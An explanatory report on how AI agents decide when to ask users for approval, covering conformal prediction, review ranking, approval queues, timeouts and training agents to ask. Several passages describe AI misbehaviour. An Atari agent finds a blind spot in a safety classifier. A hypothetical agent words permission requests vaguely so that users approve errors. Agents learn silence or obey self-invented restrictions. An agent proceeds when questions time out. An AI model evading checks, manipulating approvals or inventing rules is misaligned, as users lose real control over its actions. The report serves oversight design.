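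The right weight depends on how much users differ. More refined methods match a new user with similar people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a baseline that starts a new user with a model built from all earlier users, then moves them to the group whose model best predicts their choices. If no group fits, the user gets their own model. *PerSPL* (2026) uses a shared pool of unlabeled responses and fits an isotonic correction for each user. It still needs some labeled answers from each person, and in one set of tests it improved accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 points over training on those answers alone.

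### Conformal prediction

Another approach leaves the scores as they are and chooses a cutoff that comes with a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this method, called conformal prediction, to planning with language models. Their system, KnowNo, might receive an instruction to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. It decides whether to ask in four steps:

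1. Before the robot starts work, people label the correct next step in 400 example scenarios, and the researchers record the probability the language model gave to each correct step.
2. For a target of 85%, they find a cutoff that about 85% of those probabilities reach. In the basic version of the method, this is the 341st highest of the 400.
3. In a new situation, the model lists possible steps, and the robot keeps every one whose probability reaches the cutoff.
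4. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If the cutoff were 20%, and the plastic bowl had a probability of 70% and the metal one 25%, the robot would ask. It would go ahead if the probabilities were 90% and 8%.

The method guarantees that the correct step will be among those kept at least 85% of the time, provided that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, although the robot then asks more questions. The robot's success also depends on a person answering correctly and on the robot being able to carry out the step.

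KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with, but it still needed a lot. In one test, a robot arm sorted food according to the tastes of a simulated person. With a target of 75%, it asked for help in 92% of trials, and its plans were right in 76%, compared with 41% without help.

Later systems ask more selectively. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the robot asks only if the person's possible intentions call for different actions. For example, it doesn't need to ask whether the person meant "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot can also conclude that none of its planned movements would work, in which case it asks the person to correct its movements. When the instruction is ambiguous,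 it asks a clarifying question in text.

An assistant could use the same method to limit missed objections. If a developer has 30 past actions that the user objected to, setting the review cutoff at the third-lowest of their scores keeps the expected share of missed objections below 10%. But the 30 must be a fair sample of the user's objections. At an objection rate of 3%, finding 30 means reviewing about 1,000 randomly chosen actions, which takes 100 working days at ten a day.

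### When users change

A developer could collect the 30 objections faster from many users, but the guarantee would then hold only on average across those users. If ten users object equally often, a policy that misses 10% of all objections might miss every objection from one user and none from the others. Lidard and colleagues observe that perhaps no two people have the same preferences, but their guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the earlier ones.

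The guarantee can fail for a single user too. Suppose the assistant set its cutoff in spring, when the user objected mainly to spending. In autumn the user starts a legal dispute with their landlord and wants to see every message to the landlord before it is sent. Those messages still have low scores, so the assistant sends them without asking, and the guarantee based on the spring data no longer limits how many objections it misses. Changes in the assistant's work have the same effect. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests when robots should ask for help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

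*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) deals with change by adjusting the cutoff after every answer. The robot predicts a range for the movement a human expert would make, and asks for help when the range is wide. It widens the range when the expert's movement falls outside it and narrows the range slightly when the movement falls inside. Because the expert responds only some of the time, the robot divides each adjustment by the probability of a response, much as SOS does. When the expert switched from wiping a surface in straight lines to wiping in zigzags, the robot began to ask for help more often and learned the new pattern faster than a robot using a comparison method.

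This method doesn't require the future to resemble the past, but its guarantee covers only the long-run share of errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for a limited time. An assistant could make many mistakes just after its user's wishes change and still meet the long-run target. Unless it asks the user about some randomly chosen messages that it considers safe, it might not detect the change.

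## Deciding which action the user should see first

Under the cost rule, the assistant considers each action separately and asks the user to review it whenever the review would save more time than it takes. On a busy day, 40 of the assistant's 200 actions might pass that test, but the user has time to review only about ten, so the assistant has to decide which of the 40 to show first.

### Three rankings of the same five actions

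Suppose five actions are waiting, and the assistant has made these estimates for each. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Action | Chance of objection (p) | Loss if unwanted (L) | Chance the user notices (d) | Review time (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename files in a shared folder | 40% | 2 minutes | 100% | 0.5 minutes |
| Email a supplier about a delivery | 20% | 20 minutes | 90% | 0.5 minutes |
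| Announce a price change to 400 customers | 15% | 100 minutes | 80% | 3 minutes |
| Send a contract to a client | 10% | 200 minutes | 50% | 8 minutes |
| Delete the "old drafts" folder | 5% | 200 minutes | 20% | 1 minute |

The assistant could rank them by the chance of objection, by the expected harm (p × L), or by the review value per minute of the user's attention (p × d × L ÷ c):

| Action | Chance of objection | Expected harm | Review value per minute |
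|---|---|---|---|
| Rename files | 40% (1st) | 0.8 (5th) | 1.6 (4th) |
| Email a supplier | 20% (2nd) | 4 (4th) | 7.2 (1st) |
| Announce a price change | 15% (3rd) | 15 (2nd) | 4 (2nd) |
| Send a contract | 10% (4th) | 20 (1st) | 1.25 (5th) |
| Delete the folder | 5% (5th) | 10 (3rd) | 2 (3rd) |

Each ranking puts a different action first. Ranking by the chance of objection starts with the file names, where a mistake loses the user only two minutes. Ranking by expected harm starts with the contract, which takes eight minutes to read, and the user would still miss half of its problems. A user with eight minutes could use them all to review the contract and prevent an expected loss of 10 minutes, or review the other four actions in five minutes and prevent an expected loss of 18.4 minutes.

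The order also depends on how the assistant presents an action. Deleting the folder ranks third because the user would probably approve it based on the folder's name. If the prompt showed that the folder holds the only copy of a lease, the user's chance of noticing the problem might rise to 80%. The review value per minute would then be 8, and the deletion would move to the top.

Even a user who intends to read the whole queue may read the end less carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. This reviewer would catch a problem in the 45th request 60% of the time. Turan assumed this rate of decline rather than measuring it in people, but any such decline is a reason to put the most valuable reviews first.

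### A test on 720 answers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar score on answers from AI assistants, for cases where people can check only some of the answers before users see them. Their formula is:

review value = risk × affordance × impact ÷ cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Affordance is how easily a reviewer could correct the answer. It depends on whether the evidence shows what to correct and whether there is one clear correction. Impact corresponds to L in the cost rule. In the main test, every review had the same cost.

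The researchers built the test from 60 facts in financial reports and 60 scientific claims. They wrote 360 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, each with a known type of error, and assigned every type an affordance and an impact. The last column shows how many errors of each type stayed unreviewed in one run, when reviewers had time for 20% of the answers and took them in order of review value:

| Type of error | Affordance | Impact | Left unreviewed |
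|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise reported as a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. No ranking could have left less than 60%, because reviewing 20% of the answers meant 144 reviews, which could reach at most 40% of the 360 errors. The two rankings differed in which errors they reached. Park and colleagues counted an error as repaired only if a reviewer saw it and a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence. By this measure, ranking by risk repaired about 43 errors, leaving 88.1%, and ranking by review value repaired about 102, leaving 71.6%.

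Half of the answers in this test were wrong, but a user might object to only a few percent of an assistant's actions. When the researchers reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, the gap between the rankings narrowed but remained. Ranking by risk left 63.2% unrepaired, compared with 55.1% for ranking by review value.

Part of the advantage comes from the design of the test. The affordance scores and the repair rules both depend on the type of error, so a ranking that places wrong numbers higher was likely to reach more errors that the rules could repair. The researchers also chose the affordance values. Raising the two numbers behind each value by 0.2 was enough to make review value slightly worse than risk alone.

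Ranking by review value also pushed serious errors down the queue if they were hard to fix. The impact-weighted share of error left unreviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8%, and reviewers saw none of the answers with an overstated scope.

This problem should be smaller for actions than for answers. Park and colleagues gave no credit for rejecting an answer that the reviewer couldn't correct, but a user can stop an email without knowing how to rewrite it. So for an assistant, affordance should measure whether the user would notice something wrong with the action and stop it. Some serious actions would still rank low, such as a change to access rights that the user can't easily judge. A developer could reserve one or two of the ten daily reviews for the actions with the largest possible losses, or have the assistant hold those actions until the user has time to examine them.

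Park and colleagues also note that sorting by value per minute is only an approximation when reviews differ in length. Suppose the user has eight minutes, one review takes five minutes and saves 20 minutes, and another takes eight minutes and saves 30. The shorter review has the higher value per minute, but choosing it leaves three minutes unused and saves 10 minutes less. Finding the best combination is a knapsack problem, which a computer can usually solve exactly when there are only ten reviews a day.

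### Reviews that would not change the decision

Reviewers sometimes give an opinion and leave the decision to someone else. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that an email to a supplier is wrong. Sending a wrong email wastes 20 minutes and holding back a correct one wastes five, so the assistant should hold the email only if the chance of an error is above 20%. At 10%, it should send the email, but it can ask the user's bookkeeper for an opinion before deciding.

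If the bookkeeper's opinion would move the estimate to either 5% or 15%, the assistant would send the email in both cases, so asking wouldn't improve the decision. If the opinion would instead raise the estimate to 40% one time in five and otherwise lower it to 2.5%, asking could change the decision. At 40%, sending the email has an expected loss of eight minutes and holding it has an expected loss of three, so holding it saves an expected five minutes. Because this happens one time in five, consulting the bookkeeper saves one minute on average.

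Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this saving boundary regret, the expected loss from keeping the original decision after learning the reviewer's opinion. They prove that its average over the possible opinions equals the value of consulting the reviewer, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

They tested the score on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had examined for five conditions. For each radiologist and condition, a model made the initial decisions, and a ranking chose which cases the radiologist would review. The majority opinion of the other four radiologists served as the correct answer. A correct decision earned one point, or five points where that kind of case mattered more. The table shows the points that review added per 100 cases, first for ranking by boundary regret and then for choosing the cases closest to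 the model's decision threshold:

| Which error is worse | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally bad | 4.6 / 4.0 | 8.8 / 7.4 | 16.4 / 14.4 | 33.3 / 28.0 |
| Missing a disease | 5.1 / 4.9 | 10.0 / 9.7 | 19.1 / 18.9 | 41.1 / 41.6 |
| A false alarm | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 |

Boundary regret had a clear advantage only when both errors were equally bad. When false alarms were worse, the radiologists' opinions rarely changed the best decision, so no ranking could add much. Choosing the cases where the radiologist's opinion would most improve the model's prediction worked poorly. When both errors were equally bad and 20% of cases were reviewed, it added 9.2 points, compared with 7.6 for choosing at random.

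When missing a disease was worse than a false alarm, a ranking that treated the two errors as equally bad selected entirely different cases from one that weighted them correctly. This held when up to 20% of cases could be reviewed, and at 20% the mistake lost about a third of the benefit of review. An assistant that misjudges how much its user would lose from different mistakes could waste reviews in the same way.

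An ordinary approval prompt is simpler because the user's denial stops the action whatever the assistant believes, so the value of a review is still p × d × L. Boundary regret is more useful when the reviewer is a colleague or another model whom the assistant can overrule.

### How a third question can reverse the order

All of these scores rate one item at a time, but when several agents work for one person, answering one keeps the others waiting. In a model where agents ask about missing facts, Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed from each task separately always gives the best order.

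In their model, each task has its own agent and lacks one fact. The person can answer one question per period, and meanwhile the other agents can search old records for their missing facts. Their proof uses an example with three tasks, which could look like this for the assistant's user:

| Missing fact | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which account a client should pay an invoice into | 4 | 75% |
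| Whether to book a hotel with breakfast | 1 | 10% |
| How much to spend on a colleague's gift | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and the agents have no other work. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1 and each search a penalty of 0.01. One search shows whether the records contain the fact.

Suppose only the invoice and hotel questions are waiting. If the person answers the invoice question while the other agent searches for the hotel preference, the first period adds a penalty of 5.11, with 5 for delay and 0.11 for the question and the search. The search fails 90% of the time, and the hotel question then adds 1.1. The expected total penalty is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1, or 6.10. If the person answers the hotel question first, it is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1, or 6.135. The invoice question should therefore come first, by a small margin.

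Adding the gift raises the cost of the first period to 5.61. If the person answers the invoice question first, there is a 90% chance that the hotel and gift questions will remain, which costs 2.2, and a 10% chance that only the gift question will, which costs 0.6. Including the first period, the expected total is 7.65. If the person answers the hotel question first, there is a 75% chance that only the gift question will remain, which costs 0.6, and a 25% chance that the invoice and gift questions will, which costs 5.2. The expected total is then 7.36, so the hotel question should now come first.

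The order reverses because the invoice agent can probably find the account number itself, which leaves the person free to answer the gift question next. Scoring each task separately would rank the other two tasks the same way with or without the gift question, so the ranking must be wrong in one of the two situations. The mistake may be small, though, since starting with the invoice when all three questions are waiting is only 4% worse than the best choice.

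The reversal depends on the agents' ability to search, which can find a missing fact but can't supply the user's permission. Wang and colleagues show that if no search can succeed and the agents have no other work, the person should answer questions in order of how much harm delay would cause, starting with the most. A queue of pure permission requests therefore needs only one score per item in this model, which assumes that all answers take equally long and that the person eventually answers everything. Real approvals can affect one another, however. For example, if the user rejects a contract, the assistant no longer needs approval for the email announcing it.

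### The pairwise policy

Finding the best order exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which builds an estimate from problems small enough to solve:

1. For each task, it computes the lowest expected cost if the task had the person to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, it computes the lowest expected cost if the two shared the person. The amount by which this exceeds the two separate costs is the pair's price of shared attention.
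3. It estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the separate costs and the prices of all the pairs.
4. In each period, it chooses the step with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

Suppose a person is available half the time and two tasks are blocked until that person answers each one's question. Each period of delay loses 4 on one task and 1 on the other. Asking about the more urgent task first makes the other wait two extra periods on average, for an added loss of 2. In the invoice example, at most two questions remain after the first answer, so the policy's estimates are exact and it correctly starts with the hotel.

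The policy is optimal when at most two facts are missing. Wang and colleagues prove that it is within a factor of two of optimal when no search can succeed. They give no general limit for cases where searches can still help, but they offer a way to check such cases individually.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. Its average savings over other methods were:

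| Other method | Saving |
|---|---|
| Ask about everything, most urgent first | 18% |
| Search once, then ask | 29% |
| Ask about everything in random order | 31% |
| Same policy without the pair prices | 1% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the cost of a search with the cost of a question. The pair prices added little, though they helped more as the number of tasks grew, saving 2% with four tasks and 12% with 48. In tests where the system substantially underestimated how often the person was free, the version without pair prices came slightly closer to the optimum.

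Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers, with four tasks in each case. When searches were expensive, the pair prices saved 11% if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. The 11% is uncertain because it comes from ten cases whose savings had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

### Which requests can wait

Interrupting the user with a request is worthwhile if waiting until they next check in would set them back more than the interruption would. Suppose they will check in after three hours and an interruption takes five minutes of their concentration. If they lose ten minutes for every hour a contract is delayed, they would lose 30 minutes by waiting, so the assistant should ask about it now. If they lose one minute for every hour that files stay unrenamed, they would lose only three minutes by waiting, so that request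 can go into the next batch.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent work on other tasks while an approval request is pending. The system saves the proposed action with all its details and sends the request. Once the approver answers, the system notifies the agent and, if the action is approved, resumes from the saved point.

Much of the work companies give to agents is not urgent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the agent could run without a person waiting for the result, and some agents processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. These figures describe how quickly the agents had to respond, not how long an approval could wait, but they suggest that many approvals could wait too.

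Wang and colleagues' model allows only one answer per period, but they note that people often check in and answer several questions at once. Requests should therefore be ready when the user sits down. The agent should also withdraw questions it no longer needs answered. In one of their examples, the option to withdraw reduced the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though it raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. The agent could ask earlier because it could keep searching afterwards.

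An approval may be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the assistant asks in the morning to email a quote, a colleague changes the price at three, and the user approves the email at five. Saving the details of the action ensures that the assistant sends exactly what the user approved, but the price is now wrong. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system records the approval, then evaluates the action again under its current rules and conditions before deciding whether to run it. This could catch the price change if the system tracks prices.

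### When the user does not answer

Some requests never get an answer, and the assistant must not treat the user's silence as consent. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, compares three ways for a harness, the program that runs a model's tools, to handle an open approval request:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deny after a time limit | The task does not stall | The program answers for the user |
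| Wait without a limit | Only the user can answer | The task may stall |
| Wait, with one reminder | Only the user can answer, and the user hears about the request again | The task may still stall |

Joshi's rule is that the program should never answer a request automatically while it is running. If the user stops the task, the program should withdraw any open requests and tell the model that nobody refused them. Four of the five other harnesses Joshi observed waited indefinitely on open requests, though these observations come from notes that did not record the software versions.

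Other designs use a time limit. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that denies an unanswered request after a fixed time, without attributing the denial to anyone. An example in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels the action if the request times out. A time limit may make the assistant miss a deadline, but it never causes an action the user didn't approve.

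In the summer of 2026, Anthropic added a 60-second time limit to Claude Code's multiple-choice questions, such as which of several approaches to take. If the user did not respond in time, the agent chose an answer and continued. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a user describes this happening three times while they were working with the agent. Anthropic has since turned the time limit off by default. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who had introduced the limit, later explained that unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs. Thariq apologised for not making the feature optional from the start, and acknowledged that some users had come to rely on the questions as a safety gate, although that was not their original purpose.

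Continuing without an answer can be reasonable if the agent only needs to choose between two easily reversible approaches and tells the user what it chose, but not if it needs permission. A product that puts a time limit on questions therefore has to recognise requests for permission, even when they look like ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The approval record also needs a separate entry for "no answer". According to a reply in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the product reported a timeout to the model as a skipped question, so the model could not distinguish a user who had run out of time from one who had chosen not to answer. If the system stored timeouts as denials, a user with meetings every afternoon would appear to object to whatever the assistant proposed in those hours. Storing them as approvals would teach the assistant to stop asking about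 actions the user had never seen.

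## Training the agent itself to stop and ask

The scores and queues described so far mostly belong to software outside the agent, which holds an action and decides whether to show it to the user. A developer can also train the agent's model to ask, making stopping a step it can choose, like calling a tool. The agent then decides both when to ask and how to word the question. One drawback is that the developer may no longer have a visible threshold to adjust, because training determines how readily the agent asks.

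### Learning from recorded interventions

The most direct training data is a record of the moments when people stepped in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, collected this data while agents learned to play Atari games. A person watched each game for the first 4.5 hours and blocked every move that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as losing a life. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced deaths in Road Runner about 50-fold.

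The agent had learned to get past an earlier version of the Road Runner classifier. It could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier didn't recognise the danger. It then died almost as often as it would have without any blocking. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained classifier cut the death rate 20-fold. Similarly, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks could find gaps in a model of its user's objections.

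Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophic moves without blocking them. The agent never entirely stopped making them. In Pong, this was because further training kept overwriting what it had learned. Training an agent to ask is therefore a poor substitute for an outside block on the most serious actions.

Collecting the record also takes a long time if bad actions are rare. The person in the Pong experiment spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one catastrophe in every 166, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four hours. If the agent had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

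Robotics researchers have since developed other uses for interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a penalty. The robot can then learn from the fact that someone stepped in, even if the person's next actions were not ideal.

### Predicting when web users step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded people's interventions as they used a language-model agent in their browser. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks, half set by the researchers and half of their own choice. The 400 sessions contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by the users. Some users almost never intervened, some took over near the end and finished the task themselves, and others passed control back and forth.

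The researchers trained models to read the session so far, the current page and the agent's next action, and then predict whether to continue or ask the user. They used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, and left out the users who never intervened. People had stepped in at 37 of the test steps. The counts in this table follow from the accuracy and F1 scores in the paper:

| Model | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms | Accuracy |
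|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the models they started from did far worse than a policy of never asking. The trained Gemma model matched the accuracy of never asking and still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. It outperformed the general models because it raised far fewer false alarms.

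In a follow-up study, 16 people used an agent that asked only when a trained model predicted they would intervene. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original agent was rated. However, 12 of the 16 had never used the original, so the comparison is mostly between different people.

Interventions are also an imperfect record of what users want to review. People in the study stepped in to correct errors and to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, but also because the agent struggled with drop-down menus and captchas. A model trained on all of these interventions may learn to ask when a website is awkward to use. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains agents to question one another, also notes that a model that imitates logged cases doesn't learn when not to ask, so its developers added reinforcement learning.

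### Charging for questions and unwanted actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A reward for asking well could be:

reward = S − a × Q − b × U

S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, Q is the number of questions, and U is the number of unwanted actions. The penalty b for each unwanted action should be larger than the penalty a for each question.

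Suppose asking always prevents an unwanted action and doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. Then the cost rule applies, and the agent gets the most reward on average by asking whenever the chance that the user would object is above a/b, where a is the penalty for a review and b is the penalty for an unwanted action.

To see how the charges set the asking rate, suppose the chance of objection is 1% for 150 of the assistant's 200 daily actions, 4% for 30, 10% for 15 and 40% for the last five. An agent that learned the best policy for each pair of charges would behave like this:

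| Charge per question | Charge per unwanted action | Asks above | Questions a day | Unwanted actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 20% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 6.2 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 2% | 50 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows have the same ratio of charges, so the agent asks equally often in both. But success is still worth only 1 in the last row, so an agent that can refuse tasks may get a higher reward by doing nothing.

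Users differ in how much they mind questions, and training a separate agent for each of them would be impractical. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model to answer questions that may be ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. The reward is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word in the answer. The prompt states the penalties, which vary during training.

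Without training, the model did not respond properly to the penalty for asking, and on one of the two datasets it asked more often as the penalty per question rose. The trained model asked less often as the penalty rose, even at penalties that had not appeared in training. A developer could therefore raise the penalty while the user is in meetings and lower it afterwards. Both this model and the fine-tuned model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju learned to apply a stated penalty and did not have to learn one user's private preferences.

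### Rewarding the right questions

A single reward at the end of a task doesn't show which question helped. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, therefore reward each question separately. They take medical and mathematical questions with known answers, remove some of the details, and keep a list of what is missing. A second model plays the user, reveals only what the agent asks for, and assigns these rewards:

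| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training a small Qwen model this way raised its accuracy on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%.

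The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, the original model answered every clear request directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. A second model, trained to correct false claims in the user's question, answered clear requests directly half the time. The published rates for clear requests are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such requests. Still, a drop is to be expected, since the rewards penalize early answers heavily and the training questions all had something missing or wrong.

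*Asking What Matters*, which concerns software engineering, adds a reward for questions that users can realistically answer. An assistant would need a similar reward, because a user may know which client should receive a report but not which file format the client's system accepts.

### Fewer misses, more interruptions

In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on the related decision of whether an AI in a group conversation should speak or stay silent. They used language models to generate 16,000 conversations and labeled each turn. Silence was right about 87% of the time.

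A Llama model trained by imitation missed 52% of the turns where it should have spoken and interrupted at 4.4% of the turns where it should have stayed silent. Reinforcement learning reduced the misses to between 19% and 22%, but false interruptions rose to between 20% and 23%. If the assistant's user wanted to see 12 of 200 actions, error rates like these would have the following effects:

| Training | Missed escalations a day | Needless escalations a day | Total questions |
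|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 2 | 43 | 53 |

The second policy catches four more of the actions the user cares about but asks 39 more questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss one of those actions, and a user with time for ten questions could not answer them all.

The penalty for false interruptions also controlled their number less consistently than in the earlier table. Nama and colleagues tried extra penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the false interruption rates were 19.5%, 22.7% and 21.4%. They attribute this partly to the training data, where half of the examples called for speaking, compared with about one in eight in the test data. They recommend adjusting the model's threshold for speaking after training, which would again give the developer a visible setting.

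### Interruption budgets

A developer can also limit the number of questions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions per task with eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6. The agents handled requests about shopping, flights and phone service from simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The study evaluated existing models instead of training new ones, but its measure of user attention could be used as a penalty in training.

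The measure starts at 1 for each question and adds up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. A language model rates readability from 0 to 20 and the question's value from 0 to 10:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A clear question about which size a shopper wants might score 18 and 9, for a burden of 1.2. An equally clear question asking the user to confirm the only order they have ever placed might score 18 and 1, for a burden of 2.0. Two annotators tested the measure by comparing pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher burden more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their choice only 57% of the time.

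Compared with unlimited questions, the limits had these average effects:

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward lost, in points out of 100 | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With unlimited questions, the agents averaged about 49 points, about 35 of which did not depend on asking anything. With limits, they kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but a smaller share of what asking had added. When limited to one question, they lost half of that gain. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%.

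The best limit on the number of questions depends on how well the agent asks them. On phone-service tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a moderate penalty for using the user's attention, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

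Zhang and colleagues' limit on how often the agent could ask did not include confirmations that the company's own rules required. This exemption matters because an agent that reached the limit had to carry on without asking. As with unanswered requests, carrying on is acceptable when the agent lacks a shopper's preference, but not when it lacks permission to delete a folder.

### Reviewing a question before asking it

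A limit doesn't determine which questions the agent asks, so Zhang and colleagues added a review in which the same model checks each proposed question against a word-for-word record of the user's earlier replies and a summary of what the agent has found. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already available.

With the same limits, this review reduced the attention required by another 13% and the reward by less than one point. It removed 20% of the questions with the lowest value ratings but only 5% of those with the highest. Compared with no review, a review without the stored replies and summary lowered both the reward and the value of the questions when the attention required was equal.

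On shopping tasks, the review also treated options listed on a product page as things the shopper had already chosen, and blocked questions about them. An assistant might make the same mistake if it read a supplier's email proposing delivery on Tuesday and concluded that the user wants Tuesday. In tests on three models, requiring the review to give a grounded reason for each block recovered most of the lost information.

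### Simulated users and leading questions

Reinforcement learning needs far more answers than one person could give, so most of these studies replaced the user with a language model. A simulated user can reply at once, read every word, and attend to the fiftieth question as closely as the first, whereas real users get tired, contradict themselves and approve things in a hurry. A reward that subtracts the same penalty for every question also doesn't teach the agent that asking during a meeting is worse than asking at the end of the day.

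A small change in how simulated users behave can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested memory-guided review on GPT-6-Astra with a limit of one question. The review raised the reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

The agent could also learn to word its permission questions so that the user says yes. Suppose the reward counts an action as unwanted only if the user had not approved it, and the agent is about to send a contract that still has last year's price. If it mentions the price, the user will probably refuse, and the task will stall. If it asks only whether to send the contract, the user will probably agree, and the agent will earn the full reward for a mistake, so training would favour the vaguer question.

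A developer can reduce this incentive by having separate software write the approval prompt from the details of the tool call. The reward should also depend on whether the user still approves of the action afterwards, when shown all the facts.

### Rewards that teach silence

An agent that never asks can look successful during training, because most actions need no question. When Nama and colleagues drew their training examples at random, the model should have stayed silent in about 28 of the 32 examples in each batch, and it soon stopped speaking altogether. They prevented this by filling half of each batch with examples where it should speak, but they later found that this also left the model too ready to interrupt.

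Once an agent stops asking questions, training it to start again is hard. Many of these methods have the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score better than the others. If none of the attempts includes a question, the comparison can't show that asking would have helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own reward, which scores each question by how much the answer improves the result. The paper adds a separate bonus that depends on whether the agent asked when the request was ambiguous. The problem is similar to the earlier case of the assistant that stopped asking about supplier emails and so never learned that the user objected to some of them.

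### Invented restrictions

Agents can also ask too often because they follow rules that no person set. A long-running agent periodically replaces most of its history with a summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that some summaries written during reinforcement learning contained instructions from the model to itself. In one case, the agent that continued the task obeyed restrictions that the previous agent had made up.

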